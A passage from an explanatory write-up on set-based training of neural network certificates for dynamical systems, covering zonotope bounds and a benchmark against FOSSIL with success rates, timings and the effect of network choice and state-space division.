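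They compute the bounds with zonotopes, which are symmetric polytopes that record how quantities depend on the same inputs. In the two-unit example, a zonotope would give the exact lowest margin of 0.1. The trajectory requirement is harder to bound because the set where the network outputs zero moves during training. In each epoch, they therefore split the state space into pieces, discard those that provably contain no zero, and bound the rate of change on the rest.

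Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested set-based training on 13 systems with up to nine variables, using ten random seeds for each. All 130 runs ended with a valid certificate. FOSSIL, which alternates between training and verification, succeeded in 124. Set-based training was faster on average for nine of the 13 systems. It took 1.0 second for a linear system with eight variables, compared with 47.7 for FOSSIL, but 19 seconds for a system with exponential terms, compared with 0.1 for FOSSIL.

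The average number of training epochs ranged from 16 to 3,187 across systems. FOSSIL averaged 1 to 17 cycles, but each cycle can include up to 1,000 epochs, so the two counts are not directly comparable.

The perfect success rate depended on choosing a suitable network and sufficiently tight bounds for each system. On a polynomial system with three variables, a network with one hidden layer never succeeded with the coarsest division of the state space, but it succeeded in 80% to 100% of runs with finer divisions. On the exponential system, none of the three networks tested succeeded with the coarsest division, and a purely linear one failed at every setting within the limit of 10,000 epochs.
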